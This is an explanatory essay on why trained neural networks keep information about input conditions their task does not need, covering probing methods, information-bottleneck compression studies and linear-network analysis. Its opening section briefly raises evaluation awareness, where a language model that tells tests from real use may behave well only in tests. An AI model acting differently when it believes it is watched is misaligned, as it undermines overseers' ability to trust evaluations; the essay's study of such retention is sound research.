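# Why trained models keep information about their input conditions that their task does not require

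## What it means to keep information a task does not need

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's numbers. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs suit some task, such as naming the disease in a scan or continuing a piece of text. Researchers often find information inside trained networks that the task does not require. For example, a network trained only to detect disease may also carry information about which hospital took the scan, and a language model may carry information about whether a prompt comes from a test or a real user.

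The practical worry is that a network can come to depend on information its task does not require. A diagnostic model that relies on knowing which hospital its data came from may fail at another hospital. A language model that can distinguish a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness, may behave well only in tests. But a network can also keep such information without using it. Most of the difficulty is in telling these cases apart, which requires some definitions.

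In this section, X is the input, Y is the correct answer, and C is the condition under which somebody produced the input. The representation Z is the vector of activations that the network computes from X at a given layer. For a medical network, X is a scan, Y is the diagnosis, and C is the scanner. For a language model, X is a prompt, Y is the reply its developers want, and C is whether the prompt comes from a test or from real use.

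A language model's task changes during training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Post-training then usually combines supervised fine-tuning on example replies, preference optimisation towards replies that judges liked better, and reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that score well on some check. Information about where a text came from can help a great deal in pretraining but not at all in post-training.

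### Three senses of "not required"

To say that a task doesn't require C can mean three things, and they have little in common.

C may be irrelevant, meaning that it is independent of the answer and does not help the model find the answer. Suppose every scanner prints its serial number in a corner of the image and the scanners are otherwise identical. A network could discard the serial number in its first layer and diagnose just as well.

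C may be a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but isn't what the task is meant to be about. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are ill, and the staff send 90% of the ill ones to scanner 1 and 90% of the healthy ones to scanner 0. Knowing the scanner then removes about 0.53 bits of the one bit of uncertainty about the diagnosis, but it removes none at a hospital that assigns scanners at random. Whether the task "requires" C depends on whether "the task" means predicting the answers in the training data or doing the job the doctors had in mind.

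C may instead be a key, meaning that it is independent of the answer but necessary for interpreting the input. The string 03/04 means 4 March from an American writer and 3 April from a British one. On its own, the writer's nationality doesn't make either date more likely, but a reader needs it to work out the date from the string.

Radiology has a real example of a key. Hospitals store scans in a format called DICOM, whose header includes a tag that specifies how to read the pixel values but is unrelated to whether the patient is ill. When the tag is set to MONOCHROME1, DICOM's *Information Object Definitions* (2026) tells software to display the lowest pixel value as white, the reverse of the usual convention. *MIRROR* (2026), which describes a system for writing radiology reports, warns that a pipeline that skips this step trains a model on photographic negatives without alerting anyone.

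The standard vocabulary does not capture this distinction. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) defines a nuisance as any variable that affects the input but is independent of the answer. By that definition, the serial number and the MONOCHROME1 tag are both nuisances, although a network can discard the serial number immediately but must keep the tag until it has used it.

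### A scanner that inverts contrast

We can calculate exact numbers for a toy version of the MONOCHROME1 problem. Let Y and C be independent fair coin flips, where Y is 1 if the patient is ill and C is 1 if the scanner inverts the contrast. Illness shows up as a bright patch unless the contrast is inverted, so the patch is bright if exactly one of Y and C is 1 (written Y XOR C). A small mark in the corner reveals C, so the image X consists of two bits, the patch and the mark.

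A bright patch is as likely to come from an ill patient on a normal scanner as from a healthy patient on an inverting one. The patch alone therefore gives no information about the diagnosis, and neither does the mark that shows which scanner was used, but the two together determine it.

Mutual information measures this. The entropy H(A) is the uncertainty about A in bits, which is 1 for a fair coin, and H(A|B) is the uncertainty left once B is known. Mutual information is the difference, I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B). So I(C;Y) = 1 − 1 = 0. The patch alone also has zero mutual information with Y, but the whole image has I(X;Y) = 1 − 0 = 1.

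A representation is sufficient if it keeps everything the input contains about the answer, that is, if I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). This is a weak demand. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that a plain copy of the input meets it, and *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025) raises the same objection in neuroscience, where being able to decode an answer from an early sensory area shows very little, since one could decode it from the stimulus too. The stricter demand is minimality: among all sufficient representations, a minimal one has the smallest I(Z;X), so that it keeps the answer and nothing else. For the inverting scanner the possibilities are few enough to list, in bits:

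| What Z contains | I(Z;X) | I(Z;Y) | I(Z;C) | Sufficient | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch and mark (the whole image) | 2 | 1 | 1 | yes | no |
| Patch alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| Mark alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | no | no |
| Diagnosis and scanner | 2 | 1 | 1 | yes | no |
| Diagnosis alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |

A network that drops the mark before combining it with the patch is left with the second row. Later layers cannot recover the lost information, because processing data never adds mutual information (the data processing inequality). Early layers must therefore carry C until some layer has computed the diagnosis, after which the rest of the network can discard it.

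Achille and Soatto prove a general bound that covers this case. For a sufficient Z and any nuisance N, I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(X;Y). Y and N reach Z only through X, so I(Z;X) ≥ I(Z;Y,N). Since Y and N are independent, I(Z;Y,N) ≥ I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y), and since Z is sufficient, I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). In the scanner network, the bound allows the early layers 2 − 1 = 1 bit about C and a minimal last layer 1 − 1 = 0 bits, so a minimal last layer is invariant to C.

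The last layer can drop C, but the task does not require it to. Ordinary training scores only the diagnoses, and these are the same in the fourth and fifth rows of the table. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured such unneeded information in two image collections with known factors of variation. They trained ordinary classifiers to name an object's shape, then tested how far the representation reduced uncertainty about a factor independent of shape. It removed 11.3% of the uncertainty about a vertical-axis setting in one collection and 42.7% of the uncertainty about orientation in the other. When they added a penalty on anything in the representation beyond a chosen list of concepts, both figures fell to 0.0, and in the orientation case the mildest penalty left accuracy on shape at 100%. Information bottleneck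 theory includes the disputed claim that training tends to compress such information away by itself.

### Measuring retention with a probe

In a toy example with four possible images, one can compute I(Z;C) by hand. In a real network, Z has thousands of dimensions, and *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) explains why estimates of mutual information are poor in that setting. Researchers mostly train probes instead.

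Alain and Bengio (2016) describe the basic method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. The experimenter freezes the network, runs it on inputs whose condition is known, and records Z at one layer. The experimenter then fits a linear classifier, which converts a weighted sum of the activations into probabilities for each condition, by choosing the weights that make the recorded conditions most probable. The classifier is then scored on inputs it has not seen. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers, since the probes measure the network without changing it.

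Researchers often score probes by accuracy, which is misleading when one condition is rare. If 95% of prompts come from real users, a probe that always outputs "real" is right 95% of the time. AUROC avoids this problem by measuring the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1.0.

A probe's score means little without a baseline. An obvious baseline is chance, or the share of the most common class, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies that add a second one, a network with random weights. Probes can score surprisingly well on such networks. On the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that passing images through untrained layers cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%. I think this comparison matters even more for condition information than for the abstract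 properties that probes usually target, because a scanner's mark is in the pixels and random layers will pass much of it along.

The held-out inputs also have to be independent of the training inputs. Commenters on the LessWrong post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* tried to explain why some probes scored well below 50%. The likely cause was a small, balanced dataset of true and false statements about cities. If statements mentioning India happened to be mostly true in the training portion, they had to be mostly false in the rest, so a probe that relied on the word "India" scored below chance.

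Shortcuts require a further comparison, because the answer to the task can partly reveal the input condition. At the hospital that sends nine in ten ill patients to scanner 1, a probe could identify the scanner with 90% accuracy from a last layer that contained only the diagnosis. That accuracy is therefore not good evidence of retention, even though chance is 50%. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) train one probe on a baseline alone (in the hospital example, the diagnosis) and another on the baseline together with Z, and count only the second probe's improvement over the first. With word identity as the baseline, they found that information about parts of speech lasts into deeper layers of the language model RoBERTa than the older method had suggested.

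### How powerful should the probe be?

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random but fixed label, so that a probe could learn the labels only by memorising words. On real part-of-speech tags, a linear probe scored 97.2% and a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3%. On the random labels, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the hidden-layer probe 92.8%. Because the hidden-layer probe can memorise so much more, its success on the real tags is weaker evidence about the representation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still recommends checking a probe's selectivity, which is the gap between its accuracy on the real tags and on the random labels.

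Mutual information does not account for how hard information is to extract. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted messages in cipher, which in Shannon's sense contain the enemy's plans in full because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but which are noise to anyone else. They therefore define usable information as the amount by which seeing the data lowers the best prediction loss achievable within a family V of allowed predictors. This is ordinary mutual information when V contains every possible function, and roughly what a linear probe measures when V contains only linear classifiers. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase as a network computes.

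In the inverting scanner example, the raw image contains one bit about the diagnosis, but no weighted sum of patch and mark separates ill from healthy. The linearly usable information is 0 bits, and any linear score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. After the layer that computes the XOR, the linearly usable information is 1 bit. Accuracy is misleading here because a linear rule that answers "ill" whenever the patch is bright or the mark is present gets three of the four images right. A commenter on the LessWrong post made the same point about language models, where 75% accuracy on an XOR doesn't prove that the model represents it.

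Researchers disagree about how complex a probe should be. Belinkov reports arguments for using the most complex probe available, to get the best estimate of total information, and for using a simple one, to measure what is easy to extract. Both choices are reasonable for their purpose. A successful linear probe shows that C is present in an accessible form. If the probe fails, C could still be present in a less accessible form, so *Excess Separability* (2026) treats a failed linear probe as weak evidence of absence.

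### Decodable is not the same as used

A property is decodable if a probe can read it from a network's activations, and it is used if changing it inside the network changes the output. Even a perfect probe shows only that a property is decodable. Belinkov calls the disconnect between the probe and the original model a main limitation of the method, because researchers train the two separately and the probe's score does not show how the model reaches its answers.

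One way to test whether a network uses some information is to ablate part of it, which means setting some activations to zero, and measure how its performance changes. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) did this to four image classifiers: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For a given class, they sorted each layer's units by selectivity (how much more a unit responds to that class than to others) and by average activity, and divided them into sixteen equal groups. They trained a probe on each group, then ablated the group and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

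The probes did best on the most selective groups, including units that respond to everything except the class in question. Yet removing highly selective units often did little harm. Most of the damage came from removing the group that was both most selective and most active. Ablating that group in one layer of AlexNet pushed "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places, while "junco", a bird, never lost more than 60. The pattern was less clear in ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, where other groups also mattered.

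This result is awkward for probing because the property was the class itself, which is what the network outputs. If the network can do without activations that encode the class, we can't assume that it uses activations that encode the scanner. The result could also mean that the network holds several copies of the same information and still works when any one of them is removed. Ablating one group at a time can't distinguish a spare copy from one the network never uses.

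Language models show a similar gap. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split the model's activations into thousands of features. Only 12 of the 100 features most aligned with the probe were also among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing features on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features important only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

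A probe can also lead researchers to conclude that a model doesn't use information when it does. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) probed Llama-2-7B for people's birth years, chosen because earlier work had found a direction in the activations that controls the model's answer. An ordinary least-squares probe decoded the year well, but replacing one person's value along the probe's direction with another's hardly changed the model's answer. The error against the second person's decade was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A probe with a penalty on large weights reduced the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 from searching directly for a direction that changes the answer.

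Along each principal direction of the activations, the probe's weight is the covariance with the target divided by the variance plus a penalty term. Without the penalty, the divisor is near zero for directions along which the activations barely vary, so even a small chance covariance produces a very large weight. The probe then points mostly along directions the model ignores. Intervening along it would have no effect even though Llama uses birth years, and an experimenter who had left out the penalty could wrongly conclude that it doesn't.

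## Bottleneck theory and the tests of whether training discards information

The information bottleneck is a formal rule for choosing a representation that keeps what the input reveals about the answer and as little else as possible. Among all the ways of computing Z from X, it selects the one that minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z),

where β sets how many bits about the input a bit about the answer is worth. In the inverting scanner example, a Z that contains the whole image scores 2 − β, a Z that contains only the diagnosis scores 1 − β, and a constant, which contains nothing, scores 0. If β is above 1, the diagnosis alone is the best choice. If β is below 1, it is best to throw everything away. There is no β for which keeping the scanner as well is worthwhile, since that adds a bit to the first term and nothing to the second.

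Ordinary training has no such penalty on I(X;Z), and researchers disagree about whether it moves networks towards the bottleneck solution anyway. If it generally did, most information about input conditions would disappear without a penalty, at least from the later layers.

### The two-phase claim

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) first proposed applying the bottleneck to deep networks, in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*. They argued that each layer should keep as much as possible about the answer while passing on as little as possible from the layer before, so that the network generalises, meaning it performs well on new data. With n training examples, the possible error in estimating I(Y;Z) grows in proportion to the number of distinct values Z can take, and shrinks only with the square root of n. The number of values is roughly 2 to the power I(X;Z), so each extra bit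 about the input doubles the possible error, and offsetting that takes four times as many examples. They concluded that networks must compress to generalise, but saw no reason to believe existing training algorithms would reach the optimum.

Two years later, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that training comes very close to it. Their main network was tiny, with layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. Its inputs were the 4,096 possible strings of 12 bits, and a slightly random rule labelled each string 0 or 1, so that the input carried about 0.99 bits of information about the label. The units used the tanh function, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 copies of the network from different random starting weights by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights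 after each small random batch of examples.

To estimate I(X;Z), they divided the range of each unit into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin each activation fell into. A layer's information about the input is then the entropy of its pattern of bins. If all 4,096 strings produce different patterns, the estimate is 12 bits, and if they fall evenly into two patterns, it is 1 bit.

The layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), then lost information about the input over the thousands that followed. Information about the label mostly kept rising during this second phase when the network had trained on 85% of the strings, but when it had trained on only 5%, this compression of the input also destroyed information about the label.

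Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to the randomness of the batches. At around epoch 350, the average gradient became smaller than its variation from batch to batch, and the weights began to move randomly among settings that fit the data. They argued that this random movement leads to representations that contain as little information about the input as the training error allows. On the MNIST digits, they confirmed the change in the gradients but did not measure the compression.

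### Saturated units and arbitrary bins

In *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) reran the experiment with the original code and got the same result. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, a more common function that outputs zero for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged. In the ReLU layers, estimated information about the input rose throughout training.

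They explained the difference with a single unit that multiplies a normally distributed input by a weight w and applies tanh. While w is small, increasing it spreads the outputs over more bins and the estimate rises. Once w is large, nearly every output is close to −1 or 1 and falls into one of the two end bins, so the estimate drops towards 1 bit. A ReLU unit saturates on one side only. It outputs zero for half the inputs, but its outputs for the other half spread further apart as w grows, so the estimate keeps rising.

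Saxe and colleagues also found evidence against the proposed mechanism, in which randomness in the training updates causes compression. They removed that randomness by training networks on the whole dataset at every step, and the tanh networks compressed just as before. Networks that did not compress went through the same change in their gradients as those that did. Compression also did not reliably accompany generalisation, since some tanh networks compressed while overfitting and some networks that never compressed did well on new data.

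There is a more basic problem with the measurements. A deterministic network adds no noise, and Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, point out what follows for tanh and other functions that are strictly increasing. For almost any setting of the weights, different inputs produce different activations, even if the differences are minute. If the inputs are continuous, I(X;Z) is infinite. If they come from a finite set, I(X;Z) equals H(X) whatever the weights are, so for the 4,096 strings it is 12 bits before, during and after training. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the estimated curves flattened out towards this constant. (ReLU can merge inputs exactly, because it sends all negative numbers to zero, but theorists have since proved a similar no-merging result for transformer language models.)

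The binned estimate measures clustering. It falls when activations for different inputs move so close together that they share a bin. To study clustering, Goldfeld and colleagues built networks that add a little random noise to every hidden unit, in training and in use, so that I(X;Z) is finite and depends on the weights. Mild noise can leave accuracy almost unchanged; an MNIST network averaged 50 errors without noise and 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1. In a noisy version of the 12-bit network, I(X;Z) fell during training because inputs with the same label moved together until the noise made them hard to tell apart. A penalty that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal stopped the units from saturating. This prevented the clusters from forming and eliminated the compression, but test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the penalty.

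Inputs can cluster together in a network's later layers without losing the information that distinguishes them. Two scans with the same diagnosis but from different scanners may end up very close together in the last layer and still be distinct, and a linear probe can tell them apart by giving the tiny difference a large weight. In a noiseless network trained on MNIST, Goldfeld and colleagues found that images of the same digit drew closer together in the later layers. Yet even when each unit's activation was sorted into only two bins, nearly every one of 10,000 images still had its own pattern in every layer.

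### Adaptive estimators and weight decay

The ReLU result could be questioned on technical grounds because Saxe and colleagues had set their bins by the largest activation anywhere in the network at any time in training. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) found that the largest activations can differ by two orders of magnitude between layers and epochs. In some layers, every activation therefore falls into the lowest bin and no change is visible. They instead set the bin boundaries separately for each layer and epoch, so that each bin held the same number of distinct activation values. They also tried a second estimator, which adds noise in proportion to the layer's largest activation.

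With these estimators, some ReLU networks compressed and others did not, although only their random starting weights differed. In some, compression came before fitting. Averaged over 50 random starts, the ReLU networks showed little net compression. Networks using several other activation functions that do not saturate on both sides, including ELU and Swish, did compress on average, though less than tanh networks.

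Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of the squared weights (also called L2 regularisation), had a clearer effect. When Chelombiev and colleagues added it to ReLU networks, the hidden layers compressed strongly late in training, and test accuracy kept improving where the networks would otherwise have begun to overfit. Across networks in general, though, only compression in the final layer was associated with better generalisation.

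This reply supports part of the original observation. ReLU networks can cluster their inputs, and a standard training penalty makes them do it more. But Goldfeld and colleagues' objection to binning also applies to adaptive bins. The estimate shows that inputs have moved closer together relative to the layer's overall range, which can happen without the network losing any information.

Later work has not established that networks generally go through a compression phase. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports no compression in standard image networks, even with tanh activations. The review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) calls the results for supervised networks inconsistent. *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* (2023) cites an earlier review in which Geiger judged the absence of compression more likely. It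 also cites a study in which Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen found consistent compression only in the output layer.

### When compression removes a nuisance

Most of this dispute is about the total information in a layer, but condition information is only one part of that total. Saxe and colleagues measured the total and a part of it separately in one experiment. They trained a linear network on 100 inputs, of which 30 affected the answer and 70 were irrelevant. Total information about the input rose throughout training. Information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first, then fell while the network was still learning from the other 30, with no separate compression phase. To calculate these amounts, they had to assume noise in the hidden layer that the network itself did not have. The result therefore shows that the irrelevant inputs came to have less influence on the activations, but a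 noiseless network could still carry traces of them.

The bound for a sufficient Z and a nuisance N, I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(X;Y), connects the total to the part. Achille and Soatto also prove that it is tight when the input determines the answer. In that case one can write X as a function of Y and a single nuisance N that bundles together everything else about the input. Then

I(Z;X) = I(Z;Y,N) = I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y|N).

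Z is sufficient, so it determines Y, and N is independent of Y. The last term is therefore H(Y), which equals I(X;Y). Subtracting it gives I(Z;N) = I(Z;X) − I(X;Y), so any information Z contains about X beyond I(X;Y) is information about N.

In Chelombiev and colleagues' version of the 12-bit task, each string had a fixed label and the two labels were equally common. The label therefore accounts for 1 of the input's 12 bits, and N accounts for the other 11. A layer that keeps every string distinct retains all 11 bits about N. A sufficient layer that compresses the input to 4 bits retains 1 bit about the label and 3 about N.

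Now suppose that one of the 11 bits records which of two devices produced the string. That whole bit could be among the 3 that survive. Under the bound, the network must lose some of it only when I(Z;X) drops below 2 bits, so a yes-or-no fact about an input's origin can survive heavy compression. The bound also doesn't cover shortcuts, because a shortcut is not independent of the answer.

In a noiseless tanh network, I(Z;X) stays at 12 bits, and the bound rules out nothing. The bound starts to matter when something limits how much information can pass from one layer to the next, such as a layer that merges inputs, or noise like dropout, which switches off random units during training. Achille and Soatto show that if such a limit lies between layers Z₁ and Z₂, and Z₂ is still sufficient, then I(Z₂;N) ≤ I(Z₁;Z₂) − I(X;Y).

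Their main proposal is to limit the information in the weights. They model uncertainty in each trained weight by multiplying it by random noise with average 1, whose size depends on a parameter α. The larger α is, the less the weights can record about the training data. For one linear layer with uncorrelated inputs, they show that I(Z;X) plus the redundancy among the units is roughly −½ log(1 − e^−α) per unit, which is about 3.3 bits when α is 0.01 and 0.33 bits when α is 1. Weights that contain less information about the training data therefore transmit less about each new input.

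Achille and Soatto tested this on MNIST digits partly hidden by ten randomly placed 4-by-4-pixel squares, whose pattern was the nuisance N. They trained classifiers with different penalties on the information in the weights and used the last convolutional layer before the output as the representation Z. To estimate I(Z;N), they trained a second network to distinguish true pairs of representation and pattern from mismatched pairs, which is possible only if Z contains information about the pattern. As the penalty increased, the estimated information about the squares fell while information about the digit stayed constant. The method does not guarantee that the estimate is accurate, but the effect is in the direction the theory predicts.

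That experiment used an explicit penalty. Achille and Soatto argue that ordinary stochastic gradient descent has a similar effect, because it tends to find flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss and the weights therefore need less precision. This argument is weaker for our purposes because the noise in the analysis represents how much precision the weights need, while a network in use normally runs on one exact set of weights. The network may well be less sensitive to the squares but still able to distinguish them.

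### Compression in large language models

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, revived the two-phase claim for language models. Binning every unit takes too much memory at that scale, so they used a cheaper method called soft entropy. It works as follows:

1. Scale each activation vector to length 1, so that only its direction remains.
2. Choose a set of random directions, and measure the cosine between the vector and each of them.
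3. Convert the cosines into weights that add up to 1, with the closest directions getting the most.
4. Average these weights over all the tokens in the sample and compute the entropy of the result, which is high if the vectors point in many directions and low if they bunch together.

Conklin and colleagues average this entropy over the layers to get a figure for the whole model. To estimate I(X;Z), they repeat the calculation for the tokens that share each label x, then subtract the average of those entropies from the overall entropy. The ideal label would be the entire preceding text, but most long texts occur only once in any sample, so they use shorter labels of at most four tokens. At the token level, X is the current token, and Y is a similarly short label for what follows.

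They applied this to saved checkpoints of OLMo2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using 10,000 samples of web text. Early in pretraining, the representations gained information about both the input and the output. Around the point where the prediction loss levelled off, information about the current token began to fall while information about the output held steady. With labels of three or four tokens, both quantities fell, perhaps because the preceding and following text overlap too much for the model to compress one without the other.

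The 32-billion-parameter OLMo2 model followed the same path. The 1-billion model completed the first phase, then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the ideal line, on which all the information a model keeps about the input is also information about the output. Conklin and colleagues conclude that models below 7 billion parameters struggle to compress, although the OLMo2 comparison includes only one model that small.

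They also measured 47 finished open models from six families. Most were near the same point on the line. The ratio of output information to input information correlated with average performance on six benchmarks (0.52), but output information alone did not correlate significantly with performance.

The method can miss condition information in several ways. The scaling in the first step removes anything the model encodes in the length of a vector, and averaging over layers can hide a single layer that behaves differently. The method also has difficulty detecting small signals. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a typical random direction has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given direction, so a small shift along one direction barely changes the weights, although a linear probe could detect it easily.

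A bigger limitation is that the labels cover at most four tokens, while whether a prompt comes from a test or a real user may depend on hundreds. A fall in information about the current token may even make room for information about the wider context. Conklin and colleagues found that in the better-performing models, a smaller share of the information was about single tokens and a larger share was about combinations of two to four.

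The same estimator can measure information about other properties if the experimenter supplies the labels. Conklin and colleagues used labels for whether human raters had preferred or rejected a reply. Models with more information about this preference tended to perform better, with a correlation of 0.76. In two model families, post-training could increase preference information while hardly changing the total information about the input. This is a good reason to measure information about a condition directly rather than rely on the total.

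### What each layer of an image network loses

Another way to avoid estimating mutual information is to try to reconstruct a layer's input from its output. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) did this in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* for nine networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A convolutional layer applies the same filters to each small patch of its input, so they collected 40,000 patches per layer and trained a linear decoder to reconstruct each patch from the layer's output. Recoverability is the share of the variance in new patches that the decoder reproduces, from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect reconstruction).

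Among layers whose filters cover more than one position, recoverability fell from near 1.0 at the start to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the final layer in seven of the nine networks. It fell only to 0.66 in MobileNetV2, and the last layer of EfficientNet-B0 was at 0.79. Each figure is relative to the layer's own input, so a value of 0.3 in the last layer does not mean that 30% of the original photograph survives.

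Much of the fall occurs because a layer that receives many numbers and outputs few has to drop information, unless its inputs vary in only a few ways. Spiridonov and colleagues therefore counted how many principal components (independent directions of variation) were needed to cover 98% of the variance in the patches, and divided by the number of output channels to get a ratio they call effective compression. Across networks, its rank correlation with recoverability ranged from −0.55 to −0.91.

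Four layers of ResNet50 illustrate this well. Each one turns patches of 1,152 numbers into 128 outputs, a ninefold reduction on paper, but their recoverability varies widely:

| Layer in the group | Effective compression | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| Second | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| Third | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| Fourth | 7.6 | 0.38 |

To find out how much of the loss comes from training, Spiridonov and colleagues replaced the trained filters of one layer at a time with random ones and fitted a new decoder. Averaged over layers, the trained filters ranged from 0.103 worse than random in AlexNet to 0.039 better in a ResNet18 trained on small images. They were worse in 10 of 13 models, but by only 0.003 in ResNet50. So recoverability can drop a lot with depth in a network whose trained filters lose hardly more than random filters of the same shape.

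A difference near zero can result from opposing effects. Spiridonov and colleagues copied single properties of the trained filters onto random ones. In ResNet50, copying the directions the filters respond to raised recoverability by 0.035. Copying the relative strengths of those directions lowered it by 0.021, and copying how often the units are active lowered it by 0.022.

The comparison with random filters covers only the layer under test. Both sets of filters receive the same patches from earlier trained layers, so any information those layers removed is missing from both. Recoverability also gives most weight to features that vary a lot. In a simplified calculation with Gaussian inputs, Spiridonov and colleagues found trained ResNet18 filters that carried less information than random ones but allowed better reconstruction when noise was low. A faint trace of a camera or scanner would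 contribute very little variance, so a layer's recoverability would not reliably show whether the layer kept the trace.

### What the training loss leaves undetermined

Compression does happen under some conditions, such as noise inside the network, penalties on the weights, and layers too narrow for their inputs. But the prediction loss alone cannot guarantee it. If a network already predicts the diagnosis perfectly, its last hidden layer can be given an extra unit that copies the scanner's mark and has outgoing weights of zero. The unit does not change the predictions, so it does not change the loss. The gradient on its incoming weights is zero because its outgoing weights are zero, and the gradient on its outgoing weights is zero because there is no error left to correct, so the copy stays however long training continues.

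Weight decay shrinks the incoming weights at every step. If they lose 0.1% each time, then after 10,000 steps the mark changes the unit's activation by less than a ten-thousandth of the original amount. In a noiseless network, a probe with a large enough weight could still detect this change. But if the original change was 1 and the unit has noise with a standard deviation of 0.005, as in Goldfeld and colleagues' experiment, the remaining change is less than a hundredth of the noise, and a probe can no longer identify the scanner in practice.

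## Theoretical reasons for networks to keep information

Ordinary training can leave something similar to that copying unit in place without an engineer adding it by hand. A network's random initial weights mix some of everything in the input into every hidden unit, and training removes information about the scanner only where it affects the output. Theorists have also found other reasons to expect networks to keep information. Transformers almost never map two different inputs to the same representation, some classifiers must recover the factors behind the data to minimise their loss, and a language model needs information about a text's source to predict how the text continues.

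### What training leaves in place

A two-layer linear network is enough to show how information that the task does not require can remain after training. Suppose the diagnosis s and the scanner n are independent, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and both feed every hidden unit. The hidden layer is h = as + bn, where the vectors a and b contain the weights from the diagnosis and the scanner. The output is the weighted sum w·h, and the network is trained to make it equal s.

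With the squared error ½(w·h − s)², one gradient step with learning rate η changes b by

−η (w·h − s) n w.

Everything in front of the final w is a single number, so the step always moves b along w, the direction in the hidden layer that feeds the output. The step doesn't change any part of b at right angles to w.

If a network has two hidden units and its output weights are held for now at w = (1, 0), only the first unit feeds the output. The random starting weights might be a = (0.2, 0.3) for the diagnosis and b = (0.6, 0.8) for the scanner. Averaged over the data, each training step multiplies the scanner's weight into the first unit by 1 − η. With η = 0.1, that weight falls from 0.6 to 0.003 in 50 steps, while the diagnosis's weight rises to nearly 1. The second unit keeps its starting weights, 0.3 for the diagnosis and 0.8 for the scanner. A linear probe that subtracts 0.3 times the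 first unit from the second gets almost exactly 0.8n, where n encodes the scanner, so it identifies the scanner every time.

In real training the output weights change too, so w changes direction, but this doesn't eliminate b either. When training steps are very small, the matrix aaᵀ + bbᵀ − wwᵀ stays constant. In a network with at least three hidden units, random starting weights almost surely give this matrix two positive eigenvalues. If b shrank to zero, the matrix would be aaᵀ − wwᵀ, which has at most one positive eigenvalue, so b can't shrink to zero. Since the trained output responds to a and not to b, the two vectors point in different directions, and a linear probe can tell them apart.

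Weight decay removes leftover weights, but slowly. Suppose it shrinks every weight by 0.01% at each step. Training to reduce the loss keeps restoring the weight from the diagnosis to the first unit, but nothing restores the weights into the second unit, so they keep shrinking. The last column of the table shows the case where each unit has added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01.

| Steps | Scanner's weight into the second unit | Factor that restores it | Probe's AUROC, no noise | Probe's AUROC, noise |
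|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 | 2.7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50,000 | 0.0054 | 148 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 100,000 | 0.000036 | 22,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A larger weight in the probe makes up for the shrinkage, but it magnifies any noise as much as the signal.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived every optimal solution of a two-layer linear network. The one with the smallest total squared weights, which weight decay favours, drops all the input directions that the task doesn't need. The others can carry these directions in almost any arrangement, as long as the output weights cancel their effect on the output. To illustrate this freedom, they found an optimal solution whose hidden activations, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant.

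They also worked out that noise in the weights favours dropping the irrelevant directions, because the expected error it adds grows with the total squared activation in the hidden layer. Noise in the inputs does not have this effect, because the expected error it adds depends only on the overall map from input to output. In the scanner example, if the second unit's output weight varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a network that keeps the scanner has an average squared error 0.1² × 0.8² = 0.0064 higher than one that has dropped it.

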